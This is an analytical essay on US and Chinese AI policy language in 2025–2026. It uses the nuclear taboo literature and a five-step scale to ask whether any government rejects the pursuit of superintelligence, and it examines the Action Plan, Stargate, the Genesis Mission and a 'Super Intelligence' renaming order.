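# American Dominance Language and Chinese Governance Language on Advanced AI in 2025, and Whether Any State Rejects the Pursuit of Superintelligence

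## What it means for a state to call the pursuit of superintelligence illegitimate

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It is more advanced than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across the full range of intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary by speaker, and some speakers switch between the two terms. A bid for superintelligence is a deliberate effort by a state or a company to build it. It is hard to tell whether any government holds that nobody may rightly make such a bid, because governments rarely mention superintelligence even though they talk about AI constantly.

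A state's language about AI dominance or cooperation does not show whether it rejects the pursuit of superintelligence, as two plans from July 2025 illustrate. On 23 July the US administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, and its official summary opens with the claim that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Three days later, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called AI "an international public good" and appealed for global solidarity. Neither the American summary nor the Chinese text mentions superintelligence or AGI. The American summary includes an item on research into controlling AI, and the Chinese plan encourages "bold experimentation and exploration". A government can want to win a race for better products without having a view on superintelligence, while one that wants AI governed in common might do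 so because it expects somebody to build superintelligence and wants a share.

The plans came in the middle of a busy year:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a venture to build AI data centers in the United States |
| 23 July | The US administration publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 26 July | China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan |
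| 24 September | Alibaba's chief executive presents a roadmap to artificial superintelligence |
| 24 November | President Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI |

### Norms, stigma and the nuclear taboo

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or other actors ought to behave. Stigma is social disapproval of an act or of those who commit it. A government that calls a bid for superintelligence illegitimate is appealing to a norm, which goes further than calling the bid dangerous. It might think a project is reckless because so little is known about controlling such a system, yet still think a more careful builder would be entitled to go ahead.

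The atomic bomb is the best-studied case of states coming to treat a powerful technology as off limits. Nina Tannenwald's article "The Nuclear Taboo" (1999) asks why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Deterrence, or fear of retaliation, is the usual explanation, and it fits the two superpowers after the late 1950s but leaves many other cases unexplained. The United States at first had a monopoly on the bomb and then an overwhelming lead, yet it did not use the bomb in Korea. It also did not use it in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, though neither enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Britain did not use it in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union did not use it in Afghanistan. Tannenwald's later book, also titled *The Nuclear Taboo*, adds the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. Deterrence also does not easily explain why states without the bomb attacked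 states that had it, as Argentina did to Britain in 1982.

Tannenwald argues that a prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons developed after 1945 and became something close to a taboo. In this account, a taboo is an especially forceful norm that people associate with danger and come to take for granted. The taboo is the belief that the act is wrong, so the fact that nobody commits the act does not prove that a taboo exists. Tannenwald claims only that the record makes no sense without the taboo, not that the taboo explains all or even most of the restraint.

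Fear of retaliation, ordinary prudence and a taboo would each explain why states don't use nuclear weapons, so the evidence for a taboo has to come from the reasons officials gave, often in private. If only material calculation mattered, the records should show officials weighing only escalation, stockpiles and military usefulness. If there was a taboo, the records should also contain what Tannenwald calls "taboo talk". In some of that talk, officials treat other people's disapproval as a drawback, and in some they treat using the weapons as wrong whatever the consequences.

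Tannenwald compared four American decisions, all taken when no enemy could have retaliated effectively with nuclear weapons. Between the first and the last, the burden of proof moved from those who opposed using the bomb to those who would even raise the idea. In 1945 the few officials with doubts had to make the case against the bomb, and almost nobody listened. During the Korean War the Joint Chiefs of Staff had military objections, including a small stockpile and too few good targets, but a State Department official also warned that world opinion would judge an atomic attack quite differently from a conventional one with identical results. In 1969 the Nixon administration planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly with nuclear weapons, and dropped the plan after huge public protests. Tannenwald thinks Nixon probably saw nothing wrong with using nuclear weapons and held back because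 other people did. By 1991, when asked about small nuclear weapons in the Gulf, the White House chief of staff reportedly answered, "we just don't do things like that".

That shift is the part of the method that is easiest to apply elsewhere. It can be used to ask whether the builder of any technology or the person objecting to it has to justify themselves.

Critics of the argument include Scott Sagan, another political scientist, who prefers to speak of a "tradition" of non-use based on prudence and worry about setting a precedent. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, replied that officials themselves described non-use as an obligation and not just a sensible rule. The article also offers a test of whether a norm is a taboo, which is whether it still binds everyone else after one party violates it. Restraint that depends on reciprocity fails this test, because once one side breaks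 it, the other feels free to follow. Tannenwald concedes that the nuclear taboo might not pass either, and that even a limited use of nuclear weapons could destroy it.

Survey evidence supports the theory less well. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) reports an experiment on the American public that found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with attitudes that depended on military usefulness. A researcher writing in Lawfare asked respondents in the United States and India about hypothetical attacks on targets without nuclear weapons, and between 37 and 54 percent supported them even when a foreign country was the attacker. Survey respondents don't carry the responsibility that officials carry in a war, and Tannenwald's best evidence is about officials. But the taboo is supposed to work partly through domestic opinion, so these results weaken the case for the theory. I think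 there is good evidence that the norm exists among American decision makers, but much weaker evidence that the public holds it deeply.

The nuclear taboo prohibits first use but not possession, whereas a norm against pursuing superintelligence would have to prohibit building it. Grassroots campaigners, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations promoted the taboo, with help from Soviet propaganda, while the government of the most powerful state, the United States, resisted it. A great power's refusal to condemn something is therefore weak evidence that no stigma can form around it.

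Tannenwald also noticed that once officials had put nuclear weapons in a category of their own, other very destructive weapons attracted less scrutiny as a side effect, such as the fuel-air explosives that coalition forces used in 1991. A norm against "superintelligence" could similarly reduce scrutiny of systems that fall just short of wherever states drew the line.

### Three objections, worked through on the bomb

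People who oppose a bid for superintelligence may object to the holder, because the wrong party would win; to exclusivity, because one party would keep the technology for itself; or to the act, because they think nobody should attempt it. Someone who says "they must not build this" could have any of these objections in mind, and asking what would satisfy them helps identify which.

A state that objects only to who holds a technology would be satisfied if someone else held it. Tannenwald quotes an official in George W. Bush's administration: "My ideal number of nuclear weapons states is one." States often make this complaint in more principled language. The Soviet Union denounced atomic weapons through the 1950s, although it had tested its own in 1949. It relied more on conventional forces than the United States did, so a norm against nuclear use would have constrained it less. China's leaders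 took part in the 1950 Stockholm campaign to ban the bomb, hoping to inhibit American use in Korea, and China later became a nuclear power.

Sharing a technology can satisfy a state that objects to others having exclusive control of it. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows how states can share nuclear technology without sharing the weapon. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Every other party promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV protects the right of all parties to use nuclear energy peacefully and take part in exchanges of technology. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on disarmament but sets no deadline,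 so the treaty limits who may hold nuclear weapons for now without approving the five arsenals permanently.

India, which stayed outside that treaty, shows that speeches condemning an act are not reliable evidence that a state has rejected it for good. Its leaders spent years calling nuclear weapons immoral, but India tested them in May 1998. It then promised not to use them first and criticized the established nuclear powers for refusing to promise the same.

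The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) is the clearest objection to the act itself. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, possess or use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. The treaty lists no permitted holders. A nuclear-armed state may join, but it must take its weapons out of operation at once and destroy them by an agreed deadline. The preamble also gives a moral reason, describing any use as "abhorrent to the principles of humanity".

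By the end of November 2026, the nuclear ban treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to a UN News report in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). At the close of its first review conference on 4 December, the parties adopted by consensus a declaration against what they called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The nuclear powers were not among them, according to the headline of Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). So most states can reject an act while every state that commits it carries on. South Africa, whose ambassador presided over the conference, is unusual in having built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up. That is far better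 evidence of conviction than a signature from a country that never had any.

### A five-step scale

The scale below was made for this comparison, and no government or treaty uses it. It applies only to superintelligence. A government with many rules on the risks of AI in general may still have taken no position on superintelligence.

1. Open pursuit: the government says it aims to build superintelligence, or backs a bid in those terms.
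2. Silence: its official texts do not address the subject.
3. Managing risks: it accepts that somebody may build superintelligence and asks for safeguards.
4. Restraint if others also hold back: it would stop or slow down, provided its rivals did the same.
5. Rejection of the act for everyone: it holds that nobody may rightly build superintelligence, itself and its allies included.

Going by the American summary and the Chinese text alone, both July plans sit at step two, for all the difference in tone.

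If a government has never argued about superintelligence in public, its silence is better read as the absence of a position than as a taboo too obvious to mention. Tannenwald points out that a very deep norm can become an unspoken assumption, and a White House official recalled that nuclear use "never came up" during the Gulf crisis. But that silence followed more than four decades of open argument. Officials also said little in 1945 about whether to use the bomb, because they assumed that they would.

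Managing the risks of superintelligence is very different from rejecting its pursuit, even though both involve a lot of talk about danger. A government that demands safety tests implies that a system which passes them may go ahead. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, rejected that reasoning about nuclear weapons at the 2026 conference. "There is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability," she said, according to allAfrica. A government at step five would have to say something similar about superintelligence.

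Conditional restraint is harder to tell from outright rejection, because a state that thinks an act is wrong will still want its rivals bound and inspected. The reciprocity test helps here. India proposed a pact with Pakistan under which neither would use nuclear weapons first, and Pakistan, much weaker in conventional forces, declined. Restraint under such a pact depends on the other side accepting it. A government that says it would resume work on superintelligence once a rival did belongs at step four, however strongly it describes the danger.

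A state can object to who holds superintelligence, or to only one party having it, and still remain at step one, because that state may be building it as fast as it can. Only an objection to the pursuit itself leads to step five.

### Limits of reading policy from official words

Some of the contrast in tone may come only from the difference in audience. The American summary promises prosperity and security to "the American people", while the Chinese plan was released at an international conference and makes repeated offers to developing countries. Public statements can also be tougher than private policy. During the Gulf War, American officials hinted at a nuclear reply after President George H. W. Bush had already decided against one, an approach Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity". Statements that go against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Alexander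 Haig, a hard-liner who had helped plan the 1969 attack, had no reason to invent a constraint on nuclear weapons, yet he complained that the moral argument against them had taken on the force of religious belief.

Ambiguous terms add another difficulty. The Chinese term that translators usually render as "artificial general intelligence" can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less dramatic idea. "Controllable" can refer to human control over a machine or to China's control over its own technology supply. Since 29 September 2026, the US administration has used "Super Intelligence", capitalized, as its official name for all AI, so the phrase in a later American document may not refer to superintelligence as defined here.

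Finally, people and institutions within a country can disagree. The US Congress banned the development of low-yield nuclear warheads in 1993, but within a decade some American military planners were interested in new warheads for destroying bunkers. A bill in Congress to outlaw superintelligence would show its sponsors' views, but it would become the position of the United States only if it passed. Similarly, Alibaba's roadmap is evidence of what one Chinese company wants. The Chinese government's view has to be judged by what the government says, funds, permits or stops.

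## The American position: a race that must be won

Donald Trump made dominance in AI the official policy of the United States on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office and six months before the Action Plan came out. Executive Order 14179 states the policy as "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order, which directs federal agencies but cannot change laws passed by Congress, gave three White House officials 180 days to write a plan to carry it out. Agencies also had to review their actions under President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, which Trump had already revoked, and suspend or rescind any that hindered dominance.

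The 180 days ran out on 22 July, and the administration published the plan the next day. Its three signatories held the posts listed in the order: Michael Kratsios was the president's science adviser, David Sacks the special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio the national security adviser.

### What the race is for

*America's AI Action Plan* opens with a statement by Trump that it is "a national security imperative" to reach and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A country with a close rival would fall short of this goal even if it stayed ahead. Unchallenged dominance therefore requires the United States to hold competitors back as well as move faster itself, and the plan includes measures for both.

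The official texts are inconsistent about whether America already has dominance. The January order refers to sustaining it, while the plan's first sentence refers to achieving it. A later page of the plan describes the United States as the current leader in data centers, computing hardware and models. The texts are most consistent if read to mean that America is ahead but could lose its lead.

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write that the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race." Americans count the space race as won because astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. The plan names no equivalent achievement that would mark the end of the AI race, though superintelligence would be an obvious candidate.

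The words "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "AGI" appear nowhere in the 23 pages of the Action Plan. The plan comes closest when it says that America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", and when it calls for research into breakthroughs that could change AI as much as large language models did. Most of the plan is about nearer-term concerns. It says that slow adoption by large organizations holds back the benefits of AI more than any shortage of good models. It also promises that AI will complement American workers and not replace them, which suggests that the government did not expect superintelligence.

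The full plan, like its summary, is therefore at step two of the scale, silence. Nothing in it would stop an American company that found a way to build superintelligence, and the plan's demand for the most powerful systems in the world would cover such a system.

The signatories write that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and will gain economically and militarily as a result. An ecosystem here means the chips, data centers, models and applications that a country produces, along with the people and companies that build on them, so the race is largely about market share.

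### The three pillars

The plan has 30 policy headings under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most entries under these headings are recommendations to federal agencies, so the plan shows what the administration wanted in July 2025, not necessarily what it later did.

The innovation pillar mostly removes obstacles for private companies. The White House budget office would work with every agency to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. Agencies that fund AI would consider how strictly a state regulates AI, and would give the state less if its rules might make the funding less effective. The government would buy large language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". It would also give all federal employees access to the most advanced language models if their work could benefit from them.

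The plan's slogan for infrastructure is "Build, Baby, Build!" The government would exempt data centers from some environmental reviews and allow them on federal land. To supply them with electricity, it would keep power plants from closing too early and connect new sources, including nuclear ones, to the grid faster. The plan also includes a program to train electricians and heating and cooling technicians, because its signatories think there are too few for the planned construction.

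The plan's international pillar is meant to hold rivals back. The Commerce Department would assemble export packages, covering everything from hardware to applications, for "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". To limit what adversaries get, officials would explore using location checks on advanced chips to make sure they were not in countries of concern, and would restrict exports of both chipmaking machines and their components. Allies that sold adversaries what America refused to sell them could face tariffs.

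Of the three objections to a bid for superintelligence, the American position raises the one about who would hold it. The United States would share the products of its lead widely with friendly countries, so it is not seeking sole use of AI. But it wants to decide who can have the most advanced chips, and it plainly does not want China to have that power.

### Why the signatories think America has to win

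The argument about standards is that a country running its public services on American chips and models will tend to adopt American standards too, and that switching later would be expensive. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio call leaving foreign demand unmet an "unforced error", because other countries would turn to America's rivals and become dependent on them. They apply the same reasoning to open models, which anyone can download and modify. These models could become the standard in some areas of business and research worldwide, so the Action Plan seeks leading open models "founded on American values".

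On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an export order that takes the idea further. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) says that America must ensure the worldwide adoption of its "technologies, standards, and governance models". The administration therefore supports at least one kind of international AI governance, in which other countries adopt American models.

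The claim that standards follow adoption has some merit, since companies and governments build around what their suppliers and partners already use. But a large market with strict rules can also set standards. Europe's technology industry is much smaller than America's, yet many companies outside Europe follow the European Union's data protection rules to keep their European customers.

The argument against regulation comes partly from Vice President J.D. Vance, who told the international AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that restrictive rules "would not only unfairly benefit incumbents" but also paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations. The usual reasoning is that large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff and startups often can't, so rules meant to restrain large companies end up protecting them. Foreign rivals also benefit if they don't have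 to follow the same rules. That is why the signatories link innovating faster than America's competitors to dismantling "unnecessary regulatory barriers", and say AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

This worry is reasonable for licensing schemes that cover everybody, but much weaker for rules that apply only to the few companies able to train the most powerful models, because those companies are the incumbents. The plan doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of regulation, although it does allow states to pass "prudent laws" that are not unduly restrictive.

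The signatories say less about why an authoritarian lead would be worse, probably because they expect American readers to agree. They do accuse Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. They also want the government to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to check adversaries' systems in American infrastructure for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker). If AI will shape what people read and how states watch them, it matters a great deal whose values the most widely used systems reflect.

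That argument is strong as long as the leading country can control what it builds, and with superintelligence that control is in doubt. If people could no longer direct, correct or stop the system, it would matter much less which country had built it. A supporter of the race could reply that a comfortable lead gives the leading country time to be careful, but the signatories don't make that argument, and the plan has no provision for using the lead that way.

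### Safety in the plan

The plan has more on safety than its slogans suggest. It acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems are "poorly understood". It recommends a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for high-risk technology projects. The program would cover interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), ways to control AI systems, and ways to make them robust against deliberate attempts to mislead them. A "hackathon" would bring in academics to search for weaknesses.

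The Action Plan justifies this research mainly on practical grounds. Commanders can't rely on unpredictable software when lives are at stake, so better control would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. The same research would also appeal to readers who worry that people could permanently lose control of an AI system, but the plan doesn't discuss that possibility.

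Testing has a larger role. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The signatories expect these dangers to appear first in American models, since those are the most capable, giving a preview of what adversaries will soon have. Federal agencies would also build realistic test sites for AI and prepare teams to respond when AI systems fail.

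The plan's biosecurity measures show that the administration was willing to impose binding rules when it saw a specific danger. The plan relies on voluntary promises less here than in any other area. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA and similar material only from providers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

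However, none of the safety measures would stop a company from training a more powerful model. The plan calls for safety work during the race, but it sets no level of ability at which a developer must pause and states no consequence for development if a model fails an evaluation.

### Opposition to global governance

Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the Action Plan calls for working within those bodies, a milder position than the heading might suggest. It says that too many efforts by the United Nations, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and others have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. It recommends that American diplomats use their position in these organizations to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values,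 and counter authoritarian influence". On export controls, the Action Plan favors agreements among smaller groups of countries over relying solely on treaty bodies open to many.

American officials were blunter in speeches. Vance's argument in Paris counts against a global regulator as much as a domestic one. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright at the United Nations in September 2025, two months after signing a plan that had offered to work within the existing bodies. The two positions are compatible if the objection is to an international authority with power over American developers, not to international meetings and standards.

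Kratsios kept to this line a year later. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, he argued that governments should avoid creating new international structures that might hold back innovation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). He also promoted American technology and described American work on testing models and coordinating cybersecurity.

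These statements contain little about superintelligence. A government could oppose a world regulator and still think nobody should build superintelligence, perhaps enforcing a ban through its own laws and deals with a few other states. But the speeches do rule out a body with authority over everyone, which is the most familiar way to make such a ban universal.

### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

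The administration kept using the language of dominance as its policy later changed. The December 2025 order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) links leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". In June 2026 Trump told agencies to set up a voluntary system through which developers could give the government access to frontier models before release. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), considered this the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. Even so, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the approach as a way to ensure that the United States "continues to dominate globally".

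The administration then changed the technology's name from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Trump proposed the new name at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made it sound fake, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. In a poll on his social network, Truth Social, 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super" over "superior intelligence". On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Technology executives signed a separate voluntary accord that day, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

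The order requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in its letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Where the rule applies, agencies also may not "acknowledge the usage of" the old terms, according to the passage quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Laws, existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as do documents that agencies have already issued, so the Action Plan still has "AI" in its title.

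The legal definition has not changed either. The order defines Super Intelligence the way the US Code already defines artificial intelligence, as any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual surroundings. Executive Order 14179 used the same definition in January 2025. The definition is broad enough to include programs that recommend films, so systems that meet it have existed in the United States for decades.

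Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president draft legislation with a new definition. By early December there was no public sign of a draft. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the old definition on 6 December and mentioned no replacement. Kratsios may have delivered a draft privately, since the deadline applies to sending it to Trump, not to publishing it. Only Congress can change the definition in the statute.

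Use of the new name has been patchy. Giella found that the State Department describes an international supply-chain project as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a large language model close to or past the "high bar of super intelligence", which is roughly how the AI industry uses the word.

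### A declared pursuit or an empty word

The administration states on its new website, si.gov, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." If "Super Intelligence" had its ordinary technical meaning, this would be open pursuit, the first step on the scale. Parts of the renaming order support that reading. Giella quotes a passage in which the White House claims that today's frontier systems go far beyond what people had in mind when they first spoke of artificial intelligence, and that further progress amounts to "a new era of Super Intelligence". Trump also seemed to take the word somewhat literally on 4 December, when he said "Sometimes it might be too super" and added that "we have to be a little bit careful".

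But the rest of the website makes it hard to believe that the race is for superintelligence. The White House site, titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, repeats the Action Plan's claim about the largest ecosystem almost word for word, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and military rewards with "security" ones. It relabels the July 2025 orders on data centers and exports, along with the Genesis Mission, as Super Intelligence policy. It also includes a competition that invites schools to become "SI ready" with "powerful tools available today", so "SI" there refers to technology that already exists.

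Reporters mostly treated the name change as rebranding. Croxton (2026) wrote in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The administration's wider message had hardly changed since Paris. When it unveiled the order, Vance again praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

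The rebranding reading fits the evidence much better, so the slogan on si.gov is poor evidence that the United States has declared a bid for superintelligence. The new name still makes it harder to object to such a bid, because in the federal government's vocabulary a call to ban "Super Intelligence" now covers spam filters and weather forecasts as well as everything more powerful. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes a milder version of this problem for organizations, whose internal AI rules may no longer match the government's terms. Officials who want to talk about machines that surpass people will need another word or a new definition. If Kratsios's draft limits Super Intelligence to systems beyond human ability and the administration keeps its slogan, the United States will have announced a race to build those systems.

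## Stargate and the Genesis Mission: what the American projects are for

The administration never says in its texts what winning the AI race would mean, so its two flagship projects, Stargate and the Genesis Mission, are a better guide to what it wants.

| | Stargate | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Private companies, in a mix that varies by site | The US government, through the Department of Energy |
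| Who pays | Investors, lenders and OpenAI as the customer | Federal agencies, with computing and models from companies |
| What it builds | Data centers and their power supply | A platform joining federal supercomputers, data and laboratories |
| Stated goal | Jobs and American leadership, according to Trump; AGI and then superintelligence, according to some of the partners | Doubling the productivity of American science within a decade |

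### What Trump said about Stargate, and what the companies said

Trump presented Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025 as a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion in AI infrastructure and create over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately", according to an unofficial transcript by The Singju Post. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, promised $100 billion at once, with "a goal" of $500 billion within four years. SoftBank's main partners are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Oracle, a software and cloud computing company. MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, also joined as an investor.

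Apart from jobs, Trump's main concern was where the technology would be. "We want to keep it in this country," he said, naming China as a competitor. He also offered emergency declarations to help the companies build their own power plants. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence when presenting the project, and his question to the executives about what AI would do for people was about curing diseases.

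Larry Ellison of Oracle also talked mostly about medicine, but the other two executives had larger aims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted "AGI to get built here". Son predicted that AGI would come "very, very soon" but said "that's not the goal". He said artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems nobody had imagined solving. Just Security punctuates the last part differently, so that "we", not the superintelligence, will solve those problems. In both versions, Son treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

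Trump answered "Fantastic" and called on Altman. The answer is weak evidence of a policy on superintelligence, because Son had just praised Trump and promised a golden age.

The government's part in creating the venture was smaller than the ceremony suggested. Son told Trump that the investors would not have gone ahead if he had lost the election. But Boak and Miller (2025) pointed out in *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment* that building had already started and the plans dated from 2024, under President Biden. OpenAI had complained to Biden's Commerce Department that planning and permits for such projects "can be lengthy and complex". The companies needed Washington to approve construction faster, which Trump was happy to promise.

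OpenAI's statement, which Just Security quotes, said Stargate would help to reindustrialize the United States and provide "a strategic capability" to protect the national security of America and its allies. This is closer to Trump's language than to Son's, though it doesn't contradict either.

### How much of Stargate exists

Construction is widespread, but little of the planned capacity was running in the spring of 2026, the date of the latest overall count. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, used satellite images, company announcements and regulatory filings to track seven American sites. It put their planned capacity at more than nine gigawatts, comparable to New York City's peak demand for electricity. That would power the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, or roughly the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2025.

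Only the site at Abilene, Texas, was operating. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's capacity from 0.6 gigawatts to 0.3 in an update to *OpenAI Stargate* on 23 April. By the lower estimate, the partners had switched on about 3 percent of the planned total fifteen months after the White House event. Most of the other sites were due to be finished at the end of 2028.

Later reports on individual sites describe steady building:

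- In Milam County, Texas, no computing power was online by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, which estimates the cost at $32.5 billion.
- In New Mexico, construction was still going on in September, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects a capacity of about 5.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2028.
- In Shackelford County, Texas, work was well advanced by October. In November the state approved 620 gas engines to power the campus, as Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, reported. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the site needs.

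The single company that Trump described has been slower to take shape than the buildings. In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that disagreements among the partners had stalled the project for more than a year, according to The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (2026). The reported delay is easier to reconcile with Epoch AI's satellite images if "Stargate" has become a name for a collection of separate deals. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge, and Stargate* treats that deal as the step from general ambition to planning actual sites. Epoch AI counts seven sites, all used by OpenAI. Oracle was to own the computing hardware at five of them and SoftBank at the other two.

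OpenAI has also changed its plans. It dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the neighboring site. OpenAI then announced its own project in Georgia, which could reach 3.2 gigawatts and cost more than $30 billion, with the first power due in 2028. In July 2026 it was still seeking partners to help finance the project, according to 李 in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元*, a Chinese financial news article that draws on Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. The article puts OpenAI's new forecast for long-term cloud infrastructure spending at $750 billion, more than the planned cost of all of Stargate.

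### Who carries the cost

It is hard to tell how much of the $500 billion the partners have raised, because the published figures measure different things. The Georgia estimate works out at less than $10 billion per gigawatt and Epoch AI's estimate for Milam County at about $27 billion per gigawatt, so the Georgia figure probably excludes the chips. At the Milam rate, the seven sites would cost around $250 billion, half of what Trump announced. This rough comparison suggests that the $500 billion was an ambition rather than a budget for known buildings.

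In the largest deal of 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on 17 August for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, with about eight gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. OpenAI's announcement doesn't use the Stargate name (OpenAI, 2026), but SoftBank is again backing the project, through its subsidiary SB Energy, which will build, own and operate the data center. OpenAI will pay rent only as finished capacity becomes available, and it plans to use revenue and money from investors. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028.

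Nvidia will supply all the chips for the site and is also helping to finance it. It is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia will reportedly cover the loss, up to $105 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* stresses that this is a guarantee of the site's resale value, not $105 billion of construction money.

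The US government still won't own the data center or its chips, but it has a larger role in Ohio than it had in the original launch. Part of the campus will stand on Energy Department land, at a former uranium enrichment plant that supplied American defense programs. The department announced the partnership in March 2026, and had earlier put the enrichment plant on a list of 16 federal sites open to data center developers, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. Baxtel, a trade site, reports that the government would own the 9.2-gigawatt gas plant that powers the campus, and that $33.3 billion of Japanese money would pay for it. If that is right, the government will own most of the power supply for one of the largest AI sites in the world.

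### The Genesis Mission, step by step

The federal government runs the Genesis Mission. Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The energy secretary, Chris Wright, is responsible for carrying it out, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Wright put Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, in charge of the daily work.

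The order opens with the race for "global technology dominance", in line with the Action Plan four months earlier, and then turns to science. Its main product is the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to give researchers supercomputers, secure cloud computing, AI agents, simulation tools and federal datasets in one system. The platform would also include foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) for particular scientific fields. Trump calls the federal collection of scientific data the largest in the world.

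Officials describe the platform as a "closed loop". For example, a model trained on decades of materials data might propose a new alloy. A robotic laboratory would make and test it, and the results would go back into the model to improve its next proposal. AI agents would run as much of this as possible, and people would choose the problems.

The deadlines in the order run from the day Trump signed it, which gives the following dates:

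| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 national challenges in science and technology |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
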